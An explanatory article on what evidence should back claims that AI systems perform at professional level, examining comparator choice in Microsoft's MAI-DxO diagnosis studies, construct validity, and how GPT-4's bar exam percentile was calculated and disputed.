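# What evidence should back a claim that an AI system performs at professional level

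## What a claim of professional-level performance says

A professional-level claim is a statement that an AI system does a specified kind of work at least as well as qualified people do. Companies, researchers and government officials make such claims about medicine, law and other skilled occupations, citing evidence that ranges from exam scores to trials that follow real patients. A deployment claim is a statement that a system is good enough to use for real work under specified supervision. A deployment claim needs much more evidence, but people easily take a professional-level claim to imply one, because a system that matches a doctor sounds like a system that could replace one.

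The US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., claimed at the Make America Healthy Again Summit in Washington on September 29, 2026, that AI can give a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country", according to Littrell (2026), in *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*. He argued that a patient's record may run to a thousand pages, which AI can read but a doctor with six minutes for the visit can't. He had made a similar claim to a senator in January 2025, describing an AI nurse that diagnoses "as good as any doctor", according to Finnegan (2025), in *RFK Jr. says AI nurse that diagnoses 'as good as any doctor'*.

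Six physician organizations, including the American Medical Association and the American Academy of Pediatrics, answered the next day in a joint text, the American College of Physicians' *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026). Littrell quotes them as writing that claims like this "diminish physician expertise and risk undermining patients' trust", and that physicians ask questions, weigh each patient's circumstances and take responsibility for the care they give. The advocacy group Defend Public Health made a related objection in *Whopper of the Week* (2026), arguing that information is only one element of care. These are reasonable points about what a doctor's job includes, but neither the critics nor Kennedy offered a measurement, so the exchange revealed very little about whether an AI second opinion is any good.

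Kennedy's department later made a much narrower claim. According to Perrone (2026), in *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts*, its spokesperson, Emily Hilliard, described people using AI to understand their health data, compare it with the evidence and make better decisions with their doctors. A study could easily confirm that patients and doctors make better decisions when they use AI together, while refuting Kennedy's earlier claim that AI outdoes the doctor.

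### From "doctor-level" to a statement that could fail

Suppose a company announces that its system gives "doctor-level second opinions". To test that claim, someone has to specify what the phrase leaves out. The example below and its figures are invented.

The first thing to specify is the task. A second opinion might mean confirming a diagnosis, choosing between treatments or spotting a dangerous combination of drugs. Kennedy's argument about thousand-page records fits the last of these best, so the task here is to read a patient's complete record and list the medication problems that call for a change.

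The claim should also define which cases it covers. "Older patients" is too vague, because two researchers could apply that label and end up with quite different people. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, asks for a rule that decides which cases count. Here the rule could include every patient over 65 who takes five or more medicines and has a visit booked at one of twelve named clinics.

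The comparator is the group of people, with their working conditions, against whom researchers measure the system. Taken literally, "any doctor in the country" includes the best one, and nobody could run a study with that comparator. Researchers can recruit the clinics' own physicians, working with their usual records in their usual time. The time matters a lot, because outperforming a doctor who has six minutes doesn't show that the system would outperform the same doctor with an hour.

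The measure is the hardest part of "better informed" to define, because the phrase describes how much someone has read, and a system can read all thousand pages and still miss the interaction on page 412. A usable measure would be the share of patients for whom the system's list includes every problem that a separate panel of pharmacists, working from the whole record, judged to need action. The measure also needs a limit on false alarms, because otherwise a system that flags every drug would score 100%.

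No study can show that two rates are exactly equal, so before they start, researchers also fix a non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall against the comparator that they will accept. Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points, and the physicians find every problem in 70% of patients while the system does so in 69%. Whether the system passes depends on the confidence interval, the range of true differences compatible with the result. If the interval runs from 4 points worse to 2 points better, the system passes. If it runs from 9 points worse to 7 points better, the study hasn't shown that the system is good enough, even though the observed rates are the same. Kennedy's "much better" is an even stronger claim and would need an interval well above zero.

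That leaves supervision, meaning who checks the output before anything happens to the patient. Reynolds would add the exact version of the system and the period the claim covers, since a product can keep its name while the model underneath changes. Put together, the claim comes out like this:

> Version 3.1 of the system checks for medication problems in patients over 65 who take five or more medicines and have a visit booked at one of twelve named clinics between January and June 2027. An independent pharmacist panel judges which problems need action. The system lists all of those problems for a share of patients no more than 5 percentage points below the share for whom the clinics' own physicians do so in their usual working time. It raises at most one false alarm per patient on average. A physician reads each list before any prescription changes.

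It's a much duller sentence than Kennedy's, and a study could show it to be false. A number alone doesn't make a claim testable. The consulting firm McKinsey asserted in the same week that AI can already perform 16% to 22% of US outpatient care, as Landi (2026) reported. That figure specifies an amount of work, but a hospital would still have to find out what "perform" means, how well the system does and compared with whom, and who signs off.

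### The kinds of evidence

Six kinds of study turn up again and again behind these claims. They run roughly from the furthest from real work to the closest:

1. An exam result is the share of standard questions that a system answers correctly, as in OpenAI's claim about GPT-4 and the bar exam.
2. A vignette study gives the system a written case, in which somebody has already selected the relevant facts, and scores its diagnosis or decision.
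3. In a blinded comparison, judges rate AI work and human work without knowing which is which.
4. In a simulation, an actor or a computer program plays the patient or client, and the system has to draw out the facts for itself.
5. In a prospective study with real users, researchers write their plan first and then record what happens as actual patients or clients use the system.
6. A randomized trial with outcome measures assigns people by chance to the system or to the usual service and compares what becomes of them.

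The order is a guide to relevance and doesn't guarantee quality. A careful blinded comparison with the right professionals can be stronger evidence than a prospective study of thirty volunteers with no comparator. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* provides a small example of a blinded design, in which physicians rated four answers to each clinical question, three from AI models and one from a human researcher who had searched the literature by hand. This design can support a claim about written answers to doctors' questions, but it can't show that a model matches a physician, because the human in the comparison was a trained researcher.

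Most published work falls near the top of the list. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* reviews 187 studies, of which 24% used real patient data and 34% compared the AI with ophthalmologists. The reviewers couldn't tell where another quarter of the studies got their data. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier review of 761 evaluations, only 5% of which used data from real patient care.

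### Why a score is several steps from a patient

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) explains that the idea comes from psychology, where researchers wanted tests for constructs (things nobody can observe directly), such as personality. Clinical reasoning and legal ability are also constructs. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks, which are standard test sets for AI models. More than half had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition, and slightly under half came with no reported argument or evidence that they measured it. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) criticizes the practice of building medical benchmarks from licensing exam questions, and its tests with real clinical data found significant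 gaps in the validity of popular medical benchmarks.

*Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) sets out the argument-based view of validity. On this view, validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of a test's scores, not to the test itself, and whoever proposes that interpretation or use has to state each inference between the test-taker's answers and the decision. Kane does not count a poorly defined use as valid, so a claim as vague as "better informed than any doctor" fails before anyone has collected data. Educators already judge human clinicians this way. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, tell them to treat validity as a hypothesis that evidence may refute. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool* examined a checklist for surgeons who set up an operating robot. It found good evidence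 that scoring was consistent and partial evidence that scores reflect real practice, so the researchers recommended the checklist for feedback during training but not for accreditation.

For an AI system the inferences run from score to ability, from ability to practice, and from practice to outcome.

It is hard to infer ability from a score because different abilities can produce the same right answers. Reynolds points out that a high mark on a legal test could reflect general legal reasoning, skill at questions that come with the necessary texts attached, or a knack for patterns in questions from familiar sources. All three would produce the same score, but their results would differ when a lawyer asks for a memo on current law and the system has to find the cases itself. More questions of the same type won't show which ability the system has, so the evidence has to come from questions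 on which these abilities would produce different results.

Professional practice differs from a test of ability mainly in that nobody has organized the facts beforehand. Gong and colleagues cite work in which diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% on written cases to 62.7% when the models had to question a patient over several turns. Their own review of 39 medical benchmarks found scores of 84% to 90% on exam-style tests and 45% to 69% on practice-based ones. They conclude that exam performance does not translate into clinical competence. That may well be right, but this comparison is weak support for it because the tests differ in difficulty and scoring, so 60% on one needn't be a worse result than 85% on another. The fall from 82% to 62.7% is better evidence because both figures measure diagnostic accuracy. All these scores come from models from 2025 or earlier, so they illustrate how much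 a test's format matters, but a buyer can learn little from them about current systems.

From practice to outcome, other people come in. A correct recommendation helps only if the doctor accepts it and the patient takes the drug.

Each of these steps needs its own evidence because, as Kane writes in a line that Reynolds quotes, "A chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link." Reynolds adds that two good studies may not form a chain at all. In his example, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and in a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a research tool. Both figures can be true while many of the reviewed memos are wrong. If the tool leaves out a controlling case, one that decides the question, in 20% of requests, the lawyers have no false citation to correct, and one memo in five goes out wrong.

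A subtler failure survives even when both studies use the same systems and the same requests. Write B for a system's benchmark score, D for whether a draft has a defect, and Z for whether the final memo has one after review. Then

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B), summed over the possible draft outcomes d.

The formula uses the chance that a defect survives review at each benchmark score, but a review study usually gives one average for all systems. The invented figures below, for 1,000 requests to each of two systems, show how systems can differ from that average. Reviewers catch 360 of the 400 defects, or 90%.

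| | System A (higher benchmark score) | System B (lower benchmark score) |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a defect | 100 | 300 |
| Defects that reviewers catch | 69 | 291 |
| Defects left in final memos | 31 | 9 |
| Defects left, as the 90% average predicts | 10 | 30 |

System A's final memos are worse even though its drafts are better, because its mistakes are rarer but harder to see. Multiplying the two published percentages would have led a buyer to choose System A by mistake.

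Freiesleben raises a serious objection in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026), arguing that Kane's approach offers little help in saying what an AI capability is. He wants a theory first, in the form of a network of predicted relations between the ability, the tasks that draw on it and other measures. For a claim such as "this model reasons like a physician" he has a point, since a list of well-supported inferences doesn't explain what reasoning would be. But a clinic judging a deployment claim can often leave that question open. Reynolds notes that a law firm can sample its own requests, count the defects in its own reviewed memos and decide on that basis, whatever the benchmark measured. The firm's conclusion then holds only for that workflow in that firm. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) adopts Kane's rule that the more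 general the inference, the more extensive the evidence has to be.

### What the study measured, and who was checking

A process measure rates how someone did the work, such as the quality of a medical note or the soundness of a treatment plan. An outcome measure records what happened to the patient or client. Process measures are quicker and cheaper, and they can catch a dangerous plan before it hurts anyone, but a study that uses only process measures has not tested whether the work led to a good outcome. In a 2023 randomized trial described by Medical Economics, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 days under standard care from physicians. That claim has a task, a patient group, a comparator and a measure that anyone can check. Time to the optimal dose is also a much more direct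 measure of what happened to patients than an expert's opinion of a dosing plan, though it doesn't show whether they avoided the complications that insulin is meant to prevent.

A claim should also make clear whether the system's use is assisted or unsupervised. In assisted use, a professional such as a doctor or lawyer reads the output and decides. In unsupervised use, no professional checks the system's decision before it takes effect. Results for one kind of use don't carry over to the other. Gong and colleagues cite randomized research in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' clinical reasoning, although GPT-4 did better at diagnosis on its own. According to Perrone, several recent studies have found that AI alone outperformed doctors, including doctors with AI help, and two authors argued in the medical journal *JAMA* in September 2026 that care by AI alone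 is likely to be better for cognitive medical work. However, those studies mostly used detailed written scenarios. When researchers watched patients use chatbots directly, the patients often left out facts that the system needed.

Conversely, a good result in assisted use may depend on professionals catching the system's harmful errors. In the medication example, a company could delete the sentence saying that a physician reads each list without changing any accuracy figure. The claim would then cover use without that check, where a missed drug interaction would go straight to the patient.

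## Check which professionals the system was compared with

Researchers choose which professionals to compare a system with, and that choice can change the result as much as a better model would. Microsoft's researchers, for example, have tested their diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, against doctors under more than one set of rules. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), a paper in the journal *Science* in October 2026 found the system more than twice as accurate as general physicians who could use textbooks and the internet. A Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네* (박, 2026), gives a figure of about 3.7 times. Both figures are correct, but the larger one comes from comparing the same system, on the same kind of case, with doctors who had no reference materials.

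### How the MAI-DxO test works

MAI-DxO, first described in the preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), is a set of instructions that makes a single language model act as a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and another picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little, and the last checks the others' work for errors. After each discussion, the panel asks a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

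The Chinese business publication 字母榜 (2026), in *顶刊给“AI医生”正名*, retells a case from the *Science* paper. A patient had been falling for months, had weak legs and bleeding gums, bruised easily and had lost teeth. OpenAI's GPT-5, working without the panel, investigated nerve disease with several tests and gave a vague explanation involving many factors. The panel found that the patient had had a gastric bypass and ate little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

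The researchers designed the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) to test diagnosis without supplying all the facts in advance. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, told Reuters. The *Science* version contains 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 emergency department admissions, according to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026). A journal case opens with two or three sentences describing, for example, a 52-year-old man in Argentina with fever and failing lungs. The doctor or the AI has to ask for everything else and gets one attempt at the diagnosis.

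Two other AI models run the test. In the 2025 version, a model called the Gatekeeper holds the complete case file, including the diagnosis, and releases a finding only when someone asks for it specifically. If a doctor orders a test that the original patient never had, the Gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because people in pilot runs could tell from the reply "not available" that they were on the wrong track. Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies and flagged eight as possible problems, none of which gave away the diagnosis.

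The second model, the Judge, marks the final answer on a five-point scale that physicians wrote. An answer counts as correct if it scores four or above, meaning the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. The Judge was OpenAI's o3, which also played the five doctors in the main 2025 results, so it could conceivably have given higher marks to its own phrasing. Microsoft's in-house physicians regraded 112 answers, half from the AI and half from humans. They disagreed with the Judge on five, and thought it had been too strict on four of those. This is decent evidence that the marking was fair, although regrading by outside physicians would have been more convincing.

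### What happened when doctors could look things up

For the preprint, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians in the US and the UK and told them not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. The journal cases are online, so a doctor could have found the answer by searching for the symptoms. The physicians' average diagnostic accuracy was 19.9%.

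The preprint's headline comparison sets this against about 80% for MAI-DxO, or 85.5% in its most accurate configuration. Those AI scores cover all 304 cases, while the physicians saw only the 56 most recent ones. On those 56 cases, MAI-DxO with o3 scored 83.9%, according to an appendix. The mismatch therefore didn't favor the system, but readers couldn't tell that from the headline comparison.

For the *Science* paper, researchers also tested doctors who could consult references. The table below combines the preprint's figures with those ICT&health and 字母榜 report from the 2026 study.

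| Cases | Comparator | Doctors | MAI-DxO | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 journal cases (2025) | Generalists, no references | 19.9% | 83.9% | 64 |
| Journal cases (2026) | Generalists, no references | about 22% | 83.2% | about 61 |
| Journal cases (2026) | Generalists with references | 36.1% | 83.2% | 47 |
| Emergency cases (2026) | Generalists | 46.8% | 80.3% | 34 |

If the two groups of doctors in 2026 were otherwise alike, access to references raised the doctors' score by about 14 points, from roughly one case in five to more than one in three (36.1%), and cut the system's lead by almost a quarter. Some of that gain could come from doctors who happened to find the published case, so 36.1% may overstate their performance. The system still led by 47 points, so a lack of references doesn't explain most of its lead.

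Which rule is fairer depends on the claim. Nori and colleagues wanted to measure the physicians' "intrinsic diagnostic capabilities", and a ban on references does that. But a language model can draw on the enormous amount of medical text it absorbed in training, so banning references for the doctors compares their memory with the model's. A professional-level claim is about performance at work, where doctors look things up. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that physicians can also consult their peers, or even a language model. A hospital that already gives its doctors an AI assistant should ask how MAI-DxO compares with those doctors using that assistant, which is a tougher comparison than any in the table.

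### Generalists on specialists' cases

Of the 21 physicians in the preprint, 17 worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. The journal chooses difficult and instructive cases. In practice such patients go to specialists or to teams from several specialties, and the *Science* study tested neither, as IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) and Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) point out.

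Nori and colleagues largely agree. They write that it would be unrealistic to expect any single doctor to master the full range of these cases, and they ask whether researchers should compare such systems with individual physicians or with whole hospital teams. Yet they make these points under the heading "Explaining superhuman performance". The sample included no specialists, so "superhuman" goes well beyond the evidence. The study shows that the system beat generalists working alone on cases that generalists don't normally solve alone.

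The scoring also penalizes good generalists, who refer patients when a case is beyond them. A family doctor who sees a strange blood disorder, for example, will often send the patient to a hematologist. SDBench only allows doctors to ask questions, order tests or give a diagnosis, so a doctor who would have referred the patient to the right clinic gets the same zero as one who had no idea.

SDBench counts a diagnosis as correct if it matches the one in the published journal report, so the clinicians who solved the case would score 100% by definition. They also had far more time and could examine the patient. SDBench therefore can't show that an AI beats the best human teams unless someone recruits new specialists who haven't seen the cases and has them work through the same interface.

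A lone generalist can still be the right comparator in some places. Nori and colleagues mention remote and under-resourced settings, and where the nearest specialist is far away, a generalist working alone may be what the patient would otherwise get. The mix of cases is a problem in those settings, because the preprint's set included no patients who were healthy or had something harmless. The researchers therefore couldn't measure how often the system would find a disease that wasn't there. They also didn't know whether its advantage would carry over to everyday illness.

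For example, suppose a system correctly diagnoses 80% of rare diseases and 85% of common ones, while a generalist manages 20% and 95%.

| | System | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Test made up only of rare diseases | 80% | 20% |
| Clinic where 1 patient in 100 has a rare disease | 85% | 94% |

The system scores four times as high as the doctors on the test, but it would still be the worse choice for the clinic. Expecting common diseases is usually a good habit, but a doctor who does so will do badly on a set of cases chosen for being uncommon.

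The emergency cases in the *Science* paper are evidence against a reversal like this, which was still possible after the preprint. They come from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of US emergency visits, and IT之家 describes them as common presentations. MAI-DxO still led by 80.3% to 46.8%. Although the journal cases got the headlines, this is probably the more important of the paper's two results because it is closer to what hospitals see every day.

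Its comparison group is also a problem, though. The doctors were again generalists, while the people who diagnose these patients in a US hospital are mostly emergency physicians. Their score of 46.8% is also strangely low for common problems, since a hospital would notice if its doctors misdiagnosed more than half of its ordinary emergency patients. The score may be low partly because the doctors typed questions to a computer program without seeing anyone, and because the Judge compared their answers with whatever diagnosis was in the record. If this format lowers doctors' scores more than those of a language model, which does everything by text anyway, it accounts for some of the 34-point gap.

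Another 2026 study in *Science* used actual patients from the emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors. The researchers graded its diagnoses at three moments between triage and admission to the hospital. Grading by stage is useful because little is known early in a visit, and a comparison is fair only if the system and the doctors have equally little information. Microsoft now plans a study at the same hospital. According to 字母榜, patients will interact with MAI-DxO directly, and researchers will compare its performance with doctors' independent assessments. If those doctors work in the emergency department, the system will be compared with the people who normally do the job.

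### Average or best, and how many

Even within one profession, "as good as a doctor" could mean as good as the average doctor or as good as an outstanding one. The best of the 21 physicians in the preprint scored 41%, twice the average but still far below MAI-DxO, so the system outscored both. When scores are closer, the choice between average and best will often change the result. An exam percentile also depends on who else sat the exam.

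The top score in a group also tends to overstate the scorer's true accuracy, because it is partly due to luck. Suppose all 21 physicians had a true accuracy of 20% and each tried 36 cases, the actual average per physician. Chance alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 7 points, and the highest score would typically be near 33%. The actual top score of 41% suggests that some physicians were better than others, but the top scorer's true accuracy was probably below 41%.

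The number of people matters separately from the number of cases. The preprint reports 764 human diagnoses, but they came from 21 people. If doctors' true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of four randomly chosen doctors could easily be 10 points away from the average of the whole profession. With 21 doctors, the likely error shrinks to about 4 points. Giving the same four doctors a thousand more cases each would measure their own accuracy more precisely, but not that of other doctors. Random choice is also an optimistic assumption, because doctors who volunteer for an AI study may differ from those who don't.

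For a buyer, the right comparison is usually with the people who do the work now, including those who check it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a law firm is considering a tool for finding risky clauses in contracts. Its junior lawyers find 75% of the risky clauses, and a partner who reviews their work finds 60% of the ones they missed. The tool finds 85%, more than the junior lawyers, so the vendor can truthfully advertise that it outperforms lawyers. But the firm's existing process finds 90% (75% plus 60% of the remaining 25%). The firm would miss more risky clauses in its clients' contracts if it replaced both steps with the tool.

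### Time, pay and motivation

The physicians in the preprint had no time limit. On average, they spent 11.8 minutes on a case, asked 6.6 questions and ordered 7.2 tests. That is very quick for a published medical mystery, even allowing for test results that arrived instantly.

The instructions may help explain the speed. The researchers asked the physicians to complete as many cases as possible during the study period and didn't tell them whether their answers were correct. At 36 cases each, that comes to about seven hours of hard cases in a chat window. Those instructions give a doctor a reason to move on after finding a plausible answer. With a real patient, a doctor has more reason to keep looking, because a missed diagnosis has consequences, sometimes including a lawsuit. The preprint doesn't show how much harder the physicians would have tried with fewer cases or a reward for each correct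 answer. More effort is very unlikely to have closed a gap of 64 points, though it could easily reverse a gap of five.

Pay affects who takes part as well as how hard they work. A modest flat fee will attract people with time to spare, who may not be the most sought-after members of the profession. Payment per case rewards speed. A bonus for accuracy encourages something closer to the care that professionals take when their name is on the work. Another way to capture that care is to compare the system with the finished work of experienced professionals, as OpenAI's GDPval test does.

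Small differences in format can matter too. MAI-DxO could send several questions or test orders in one turn, whereas the physicians had to send theirs one at a time. When Nori and colleagues made the AI do the same on the 56 recent cases, its accuracy stayed at 83.9% and its estimated costs fell from $5,084 to $3,991 per case. This difference in format therefore doesn't explain the AI's accuracy on those cases. Most studies don't run this sort of check.

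### The plain model as a second comparator

A claim about a product like MAI-DxO also needs a comparison with the underlying model on its own. According to 字母榜, GPT-5 alone scored 78.9% on the journal cases, and MAI-DxO's five-doctor panel raised this to 83.2%. The panel therefore accounts for about four of the 47 points that separate MAI-DxO from doctors with references, and the rest comes from a model that Microsoft didn't build.

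The preprint shows the same pattern. The panel raised scores by an average of 11 points across models from several companies, and weaker models gained the most. The standard version of the panel raised o3's score from 78.6% to 81.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Even GPT-4o, an older model, scored 49.3% without the panel, which was higher than the best physician's score. A hospital that read only the comparison with doctors might credit the panel with the whole lead and pay for it on that basis.

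What the panel clearly does is save money on tests. The researchers estimated costs from a fixed charge of $300 per visit and one large US health system's price list. By 字母榜's account of the *Science* figures, the work-ups compare like this:

| | Accuracy on journal cases | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| MAI-DxO | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget limit | 80.9% | $2,241 |
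| Generalists with references | 36.1% | $4,725 |

IT之家 reports Microsoft's statement that the system costs half or even a third as much as doctors. The version with a budget limit does cost less than half as much, but the version that scored 83.2% cost about 15% more than the doctors. A summary that puts "83% accurate" next to "half the cost" therefore combines results from two configurations. The budgeted version's own results would have made a good headline, because it was about two points less accurate than the other version and cost less than half as much.

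### What to ask for in a report

Readers can check which professionals a system was compared with only if the researchers describe them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. Its items on human baselines are not specific to chemistry or biology, and the 2025 preprint meets them fairly well.

| What the standard asks for | What the MAI-DxO preprint reports |
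|---|---|
| Number of people | 21 physicians |
| Qualifications | 17 in primary care and 4 hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience |
| How researchers recruited them | Practicing in the US or UK, but not how the researchers found them |
| Performance statistics | Average of 19.9% and a best score of 41% |
| Differences between the human test and the AI test | 56 cases against 304; one request per turn against several |
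| Testing conditions and resources | Text chat, no time limit, no search engines or language models |

The preprint's description of the physicians also omits their pay. Nori and colleagues themselves disclosed the facts behind almost every other criticism of the comparator in this section. They deserve much more trust than a vendor who announces "doctor-level" accuracy without disclosing any of the information in this table.

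The standard also covers reports with no human baseline. Their writers should explain why a human comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible, and give another reference point, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgment. Such a reference point can be enough for a laboratory tracking a model's progress, but it can't support a professional-level claim, because a model that beats last year's model by 20 points may still be worse than every doctor.

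## Read a licensing exam result

A licensing exam comes with its own human comparison group, the people who sat it to enter the profession. That makes a score easy to turn into a professional-level claim, as the British company Babylon did for its medical chatbot in 2018 and OpenAI did for GPT-4 in 2023. Anyone judging such a result should ask five questions, in this order:

1. Who marked the answers, and how?
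2. Which test-takers does the percentile refer to?
3. Could the questions have been in the model's training data?
4. Does the score survive a change to the questions?
5. What does the exam certify in a human, and does that carry over to a model?

The best-documented case is GPT-4's result on the bar exam, which US law graduates take to become lawyers. When OpenAI launched the model in March 2023, it announced that GPT-4 had scored around the top 10% of test-takers. Illinois Tech, the university of one of the researchers, made a broader claim in its press release *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), saying that an AI program could perform complex legal tasks "on par with or better than humans". The release also gave GPT-4's score as 75%, which was its accuracy on the multiple-choice half alone.

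Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) report the full result in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*. They gave GPT-4 all three parts of the Uniform Bar Exam, which many states use.

| Part | Time | Points available | GPT-4's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 multiple-choice questions | 6 hours | 200 | 157 |
| Six essays | 3 hours | 120 | 84 |
| Two practical tasks, such as drafting a memo from supplied documents | 3 hours | 80 | 56 |
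| Total | 12 hours | 400 | 297 |

The pass mark runs from 260 to 273, depending on the state, so GPT-4 passed everywhere. OpenAI's own figure was 298.

### Who marked the answers

The multiple-choice part of the score is reliable. A computer marked the answers, and when Martínez (2024) ran the same test 50 more times in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, the average accuracy was 75.6%, compared with 75.7% originally.

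The result on the written half is much less certain. A law professor and a practicing attorney who co-wrote the study agreed on a mark for each answer after comparing it with answers that state bars publish as good examples. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6, where 4 is generally a pass.

Martínez objects that bar examiners grade differently. Official graders follow detailed guidelines for each question, train in applying them, and practice on a shared set of 30 essays until they score consistently. The two authors reported no rubric and no such training, and they initially knew whose answers they were marking. The published examples were also an uncertain standard, because Maryland's examiners say that the answers came from people who passed, but not what marks they received.

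There are two more reasons for caution. Katz and colleagues gave GPT-4 each written question in pieces because it produced more detailed answers that way, while a human candidate gets the whole question at once. Two of the four authors also worked at Casetext, a legal AI company whose new assistant ran on GPT-4 (LawNext, 2023). That is a good reason to want independent graders, though it doesn't show that the marks were wrong.

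Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't reproduce the official process. They say they debated each mark and tried to be conservative, and that other colleagues who read selected answers gave marks as high or higher. They also published every answer so readers could judge for themselves.

This reply is good enough to support the pass. GPT-4 scored 157 points on the multiple-choice half, so it needed 113 of the 200 points in the written half to reach 270, the most common pass mark. That is an average of about 3.4 out of 6 per answer, so GPT-4 would have failed only if the authors had overmarked its answers by 0.8 on average. The doubts about marking matter much more for a ranking, because candidates' scores are close together near the middle. Martínez calculates that nine fewer points would move GPT-4's written half from the 42nd percentile of first-time takers to the 24th.

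### Which test-takers the percentile refers to

A percentile is the share of a group that scored lower, so a score of 298 can fall at very different percentiles depending on the group. The organization that writes the Uniform Bar Exam doesn't publish percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for its figure. In a footnote to an early draft, Katz and colleagues wrote that GPT-4's score approached the 90th percentile on a chart available online. The chart came from Illinois and covered the February 2019 exam.

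Most law graduates first take the bar exam in July, and many who fail retake it in February. Repeat takers score much lower than first-time takers, and they made up 426 of the 710 candidates in Illinois in February 2021. Martínez puts the median in the Illinois charts at about 264 points for February and 282 for July. A score of 300 was at the 90th percentile in February but only the 70th in July. Comparing GPT-4 with February candidates instead of July candidates therefore raised its percentile rank by about 20 percentile points.

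Martínez then recalculated the percentile for three other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The July figures come straight from an Illinois chart. The last two rows are estimates, because nobody publishes the full distribution of first-time scores. Martínez assumed that the scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 287.6. To find its spread he used New York's pass mark and the share of first-time takers there who fall short of it:

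σ = (x − μ) / z

Here x is the pass mark, μ is the mean and z is the number of standard deviations from the mean that corresponds to the failure rate. His results imply a standard deviation, σ, of about 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is about 10 points, or 0.3 standard deviations, above the mean, which puts it at the 62nd percentile.

The figure for those who passed follows by subtraction. Of every 100 first-time takers, 31 score below 270 and fail, and 62 score below GPT-4. So 31 of the 69 who pass score below it, which is 45%. (The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile, but its results section and this calculation both give the 45th.)

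The 15th percentile for written work is a rougher figure. To get it, Martínez excluded everyone who scored below 135 on the written half, as if they had all failed the exam. He acknowledges that some of them passed by doing well on the multiple-choice half. Including them would raise GPT-4's rank a little, though it would probably still be well below the average for new lawyers.

According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), the original researchers, Katz and Bommarito, rejected the recalculation. They called the 90th percentile conservative because they had left out GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the Covid-19 pandemic, which they thought had harmed students' learning. Neither reason deals with the repeat takers. The July chart that Martínez used also predates the pandemic, as it is from 2018, so the pandemic can't explain the gap between the 90th and 68th percentiles.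 On his figures, the written half was GPT-4's weaker half in every group, so including it would lower the percentile. The published version of Katz and Bommarito's paper concentrates on the score of 297 and the pass, which the evidence supports much better.

People who passed the exam are the natural comparison group for a claim about lawyers, but even a percentile within that group is hard to interpret. The exam is pass or fail, so candidates have little reason to aim well above the passing score. *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (Alexander, 2024) reports Martínez's comparison with a military fitness test, where someone who needs to run a mile in seven minutes may not train to run it any faster. If a candidate stopped studying once 270 looked safe, their score doesn't show how much law they could have learned.

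### Whether the model had seen the questions

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. It can make an exam test memory rather than reasoning. Katz and colleagues asked OpenAI to check for it, and OpenAI reported that the questions weren't in GPT-4's training data. Only OpenAI could run that check, and it had an interest in the result. Such searches usually look for matching text, so they can miss a question paraphrased on a study website.

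Training a model on legal textbooks isn't cheating, since law students learn from textbooks too. But a closed-book exam favors the model, and Martínez argues that GPT-4 in effect took the bar exam open-book. The ban on references in the first MAI-DxO study favored the AI system in the same way.

In medicine, contamination is a bigger worry because much of the evidence comes from one public question set, MedQA. Its multiple-choice questions are in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), and anyone can download them with the answers. People often describe a high MedQA score as passing the medical exam, although no official examiner has set or marked the test.

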